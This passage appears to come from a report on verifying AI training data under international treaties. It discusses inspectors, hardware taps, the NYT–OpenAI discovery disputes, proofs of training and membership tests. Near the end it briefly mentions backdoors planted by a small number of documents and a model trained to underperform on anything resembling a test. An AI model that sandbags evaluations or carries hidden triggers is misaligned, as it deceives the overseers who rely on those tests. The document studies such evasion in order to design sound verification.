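A state that wants to deceive an inspector will weigh a research programme to break SHA-256, which may never succeed, against tampering with equipment, which has often worked. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, and had it supply weakened machines. Whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, could predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had chosen them.

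A predictable random number generator would defeat most of the protocols in this field without anyone breaking a hash function. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, for example, it would reveal the inspector's seed before the developer publishes its hashes. They also describe an easier version that replaces the inspector's own taps with network cards running signed firmware. They consider it weaker against an adversary who can alter firmware or interfere with the supply chain, and want physical taps for any agreement that has to withstand a well-resourced adversary.

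A state could also exploit software errors. Some implementations of Fiat–Shamir left the statement being proved out of the hash, and Khovratovich and colleagues note that this has led to actual attacks. A competent team can find a bug like that in a few weeks, and exploiting it doesn't require breaking SHA-256.

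## Whether an inspector can reach the data that was really used

The easiest way for a developer to deceive an inspector is to present a genuine dataset, let the inspector read, sample or hash it correctly, and train the model on something else. This does not require breaking the hash function or tampering with the equipment. To rule it out, the inspector needs access to the developer's data and a reason to believe that the model was trained on those data.

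### Why owners keep training data closed

Developers treat the choice and mixture of their data as a trade secret. Text collected from the web contains personal details that privacy law may stop a developer from passing on. A treaty inspector's findings could also become evidence in a copyright lawsuit. A state may have trained its model on military or intelligence documents. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security trade-off, and assume that future treaties may have to cover very sensitive uses of AI.

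The three views differ in how much they reveal about the owner's data. An inspector who computes a secret fingerprint learns almost nothing about the contents, but needs a device through which all the data pass. An inspector who samples has to see some documents in full or have them evaluated by machine. A published hash tree reveals the least, but also gives the inspector the least reason to think it was built from the data really used.

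### An inspection by court order

A lawsuit has produced one of the few documented inspections of a large developer's training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles. Other publishers brought similar cases, and they and the Times file jointly as the News Plaintiffs. In February 2024 the Times asked for documents about the use of its work. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect the data on terms the two sides would negotiate.

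OpenAI says it made the data available in early June 2024. The parties agreed on a protocol on 4 October, and the publishers' lawyers and experts began work that month in a single room in San Francisco. OpenAI had given them a file system holding several hundred terabytes of text, a virtual machine to search it, and hundreds of software tools they had requested. It blamed the publishers for the delay, saying the October protocol was effectively the one it had offered months before.

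In a joint letter to the judge on 1 November, the News Plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches still running. OpenAI replied that their consultants had apparently overwhelmed the file system with malformed searches, and that the disruptions ended once the consultants managed the machine's resources better. By then the publishers had spent 27 person-days in the room and had found millions of their works, but they did not know how many more there were.

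On 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* describes this as an accident that forced the publishers to redo weeks of work. According to *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined Discovery; Judge Denies Motion To Compel* (Mealey's, 2024), the two sides then argued over whether OpenAI had deleted the material or merely reformatted it. They spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

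In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it did not have tools to search the datasets efficiently. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) claim that this was untrue and that OpenAI had already searched for their content, citing an OpenAI witness's testimony from April 2026. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026) and pointed to the millions of dollars it had spent on the process.

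Reading speed had little to do with these delays. At 10 gigabytes per second, a device could read 300 terabytes in about eight hours. The publishers' computing task was harder than fingerprinting, because they were searching for millions of articles, while a fingerprint needs only one running sum and no index. But a fingerprinting device would still have needed the agreement that the parties took from June to October to reach. The erased machine also shows that an inspector who keeps secret points on the host's computer can lose them. The host's engineers may also be able to read the points, which would let the developer forge the data.

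The court's inspection also let OpenAI choose the files, since it had promised only the pretraining data "that it locates after a reasonable search". This is good enough for a copyright plaintiff, because each article found helps their case. But a treaty inspector looking for forbidden data learns little from not finding it in files the developer selected.

### When the owner can replace the sample

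A later dispute in the same case illustrates a problem with sampling, though it concerned ChatGPT conversations, which are the model's output and not its training data. The parties had agreed on a sample of 20 million logs, and OpenAI still held the originals. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced over a million of the chosen logs because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error.

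The earlier calculation, in which 4,605 random lookups almost certainly find a violation if 1% of entries are bad, assumes that every lookup is answered from a fixed copy. If developers are allowed to replace missing entries, they can claim that the bad ones are missing and replace them, and then no number of lookups is enough. Inspection rules therefore have to count a missing entry as a failure.

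Privacy also caused trouble. *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge upheld the order to hand over the logs despite OpenAI's objections. OpenAI had already delivered them, but with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, and the magistrate judge called the result unusable. Redaction would do even more damage to a proof of training, because the extension of a redacted dataset is a different polynomial. An honest developer who trained on the original data but removed names from the inspector's copy would fail the input check.

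### Taps that release only hashes

Some proposals for treaties try to give the inspector evidence without giving it any data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes such a design in a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The design assumes two hostile states with the best hackers in the world, and works roughly as follows:

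1. The inspector's taps sit on the cables that lead into and out of a group of AI servers. They hash the traffic in batches, without interpreting it.
2. The signed hashes leave through an optical fibre that a glass splitter divides, so the developer sees everything the inspector receives. The developer keeps a copy of the traffic and recomputes each hash to make sure that the taps have sent nothing else.
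3. Later the inspector names some hashes at random. The developer must feed the matching data into a sealed room inside its own facility. If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the developer has failed.
4. In the room, at least three separate computers, trusted by the developer, the inspector and a third party respectively, check the data and rerun the computation. They release a short verdict only if they agree.

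The data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Each side relies only on chips that it made or chose itself, because arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust and have managed only extremely simple devices. Both sides do have to trust the parts without any logic, such as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures, but they can examine these under a microscope or take them apart. This is why the design is called "Glass Perimeter". The inspector also needs guards, sensors and surprise checks to be confident that no cable bypasses the taps.

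The design belongs to the third view, since the hashes bind the developer only if it cannot find collisions. It still improves on a digest that the developer computes. The inspector's own device hashes the traffic as it passes, so the developer can no longer publish the hash of a file that never entered the servers.

The taps could in principle compute secret fingerprints instead, which would support the first view, but this conflicts with the developer's protection against leaks. The developer trusts the taps because it can recompute everything they send. By the counting argument, an unbounded developer can find other data that matches any short value it can recompute. The fingerprint would therefore have to stay inside the device until the proof. At the end of the proof, the device would release a single bit, accept or reject, which the developer could check because the inspector would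 have revealed its point by then. A dishonest device could still leak one bit per proof by rejecting a true claim. Cankaya's draft has the same leak whenever a device deliberately causes a fault, and suggests that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults.

Training a model is harder to monitor than running it to answer users. A group of a few hundred processors can serve a model on its own, so the taps handle only modest traffic. In training, the processors constantly exchange huge arrays of numbers. According to Cankaya, the inspector needs either a perimeter as large as the whole cluster or taps on the fastest internal networks, and those taps may be affordable only if they record random samples.

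The large perimeter is the better choice for finding out which data went into a model. If every cable into the cluster has a tap, the training data must have passed through one, unless they were already inside. To check for data already inside, the inspector can have the developer fill all the memory and disks with random numbers before the run, and then demand random pieces of them under a tight deadline. Any space that still held hidden data would have no room for the numbers. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. Experiments with the method are at an early stage, and some of the disks' spare capacity may be impossible to erase.

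Cankaya presents the draft as a set of claims for experts to correct. It leaves open the political problem of how an inspector should respond when a hash doesn't match, since the cause may be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Excusing every mismatch would make cheating safe, but treating every one as a violation would cause the treaty to collapse.

### A data centre that both sides build

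Harack and colleagues propose moving the checking to a neutral data centre that the parties to a treaty build, maintain and guard together. Computations in the developer's own data centre would produce commitments to all the data involved, including the code and the model's weights. The developer would later send the plaintext to the neutral centre, where software would check that it matches the commitments and test whether it breaks a rule. Both sides would see only the results.

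The commitments could come from confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that lets a chip certify what it ran while keeping the data hidden. The inspector would then have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips, and a state may doubt that a foreign manufacturer can resist pressure from its own government. New networking hardware could also hash all the traffic, much as Cankaya's taps do. The inspector would then have to trust how the hardware was installed, and Harack and colleagues say that the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are still unknown.

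As described, the scheme also relies on hash functions. It would serve the second view if the developer deposited its dataset in the neutral centre before training started. The inspector could then sample a copy that the developer can't change, and the strength of the hash function would no longer matter. But the developer would have to leave its complete training set for months in a building that its rival helped to design. Cankaya's design avoids this, which may be why a state would prefer to accept a sealed room on its own premises.

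Harack and colleagues rate rules about computations in data centres as not verifiable today, but say they would be after five years of serious effort. They list a realistic plan for the neutral data centre as research still to be done.

### Committing to one dataset and training on another

Access to a dataset doesn't show that a model was trained on it. Some researchers working on proofs of training assume this connection. Tan and colleagues, for example, assume that the committed data is authentic.

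A complete proof of training would close most of the gap, because the committed data would have to produce the stated weights. But a developer with enough processors could carry out two runs, prove the clean one, and use the model from the other. The inspector therefore also needs to know that the model in use is the one in the proof, and that no large group of processors was used for undeclared work.

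To address this, Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that each chip occasionally record a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a log of the training run behind each recorded hash. The inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen segments of the run from the logged data and compare the results. A secret second run would leave hashes that don't match any declared run, provided the inspectors know about all the chips and nobody has tampered with the recording.

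Rerunning a segment that used undeclared data would give different weights, so the 49 random checks of the June 2026 proposal would again almost certainly detect 10% of extra data. But rerunning a step requires its starting state, and the developer can't store the state for every step. In the earlier example of 100,000 steps and 12-terabyte checkpoints, 100 evenly spaced checkpoints fill 1.2 petabytes, and the developer has to recompute about 500 steps on average to reach a randomly chosen step. For 49 checks, that adds roughly a quarter to the run's computing. With 1,000 checkpoints, the extra computing falls to about 2.5%, but the storage grows to 12 petabytes.

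Reruns must also reproduce the original result on other hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* achieved this in 2024 on three types of GPU, for models of up to 117 million parameters. The trainer computes at higher precision than it needs, rounds the results, and records how it rounded borderline cases so that an auditor can round them the same way. The auditor needs the data to repeat the training, so the method helps only after the two sides have agreed on access.

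### Looking for traces of the data in the model

An inspector can also look for evidence in the weights. Choi and colleagues rely on a model's brief overfitting to examples it has just seen. Its error on them drops more than its error on similar text, and the difference fades as training continues. If a checkpoint from soon after a training segment doesn't show this extra drop on the declared examples, the developer probably did not train on them. Choi and colleagues also have the developer commit in advance to the random seed that sets the order of the data. In experiments with small language models, their checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier work on training records.

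The memory test works best for data that the developer declared but did not use. If the developer used undeclared data, the inspector has no text to test. Choi and colleagues also need the developer to supply checkpoints saved during the run.

Tests on the finished model alone are much weaker. Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that methods for telling whether a given text was in a language model's pretraining data barely outperformed random guessing in most settings. They tested models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models had seen most texts only a few times among an enormous number of others, and many texts outside the dataset resembled those inside it. Zhang, Das and colleagues raised a more basic objection the same year. Measuring how often such a test accuses an innocent developer would require running it on the same model trained without the text, which nobody has. A state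 that denied a violation could raise the same objection, and the inspector would have no error rate to cite in reply.

### Leaving the dataset out of the claim

The remaining option is to make no claims about the data. *zkLLMPoT* certifies only a committed model's score on the auditor's text. The auditor fixes what to measure and which scores to accept before the developer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the text only afterwards, because a developer who knew it in advance could train the model on it.

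The auditor can measure the model's error in predicting the next word, its performance on a set of tasks, or the difference in error between two groups of people. The auditor can also measure the error on a single document, where an unusually low value suggests that the model has memorised it. For a safety check, the auditor can use prompts that the model should refuse.

Proving time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. For 512 tokens, about a page of text, it was 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the model's main operations, not a complete proof. The tests also used a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so the certified score may differ slightly from that of the model the developer runs. If proving time grew in proportion to the amount of text, 1,000 such pages would take about 36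 hours for the largest model tested.

This takes far less computation than proving every step of the training, as Kaizen does, but the proof no longer shows where the weights came from. A developer could have used ten times the permitted amount of data, or pirated books, or documents about weapons, and still pass a test that does not cover them. A backdoor planted by 250 documents would stay hidden unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger. A developer might also hide a dangerous ability by training its model to do badly on anything that looks like a test.

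How much this matters depends on the agreement. If a treaty limits a model's capabilities, a score on well-chosen tasks serves that purpose more directly than a list of training documents, as long as the model has no reason to underperform. If a treaty limits the amount of data or bans certain sources, a score can't replace the missing evidence.

Dropping the dataset also makes the mathematics much easier. zkLLMPoT is an argument, because the auditor accepts a commitment to weights that it can't see. But a trillion weights at four bytes each take up 4 terabytes, far less than a petabyte, and a device could read them in about seven minutes at 10 gigabytes per second, keeping only a secret fingerprint. The computation of a score is also shallow. If it had 10,000 layers, like a single training step in the earlier example, GKR would need about a million rounds, which would take ten seconds with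 both machines in one room. If the developer let the device read the weights, an inspector could therefore check a score without assuming any limit on the developer's computing power. Many developers would refuse, because a rival who copied the weights would have the model.
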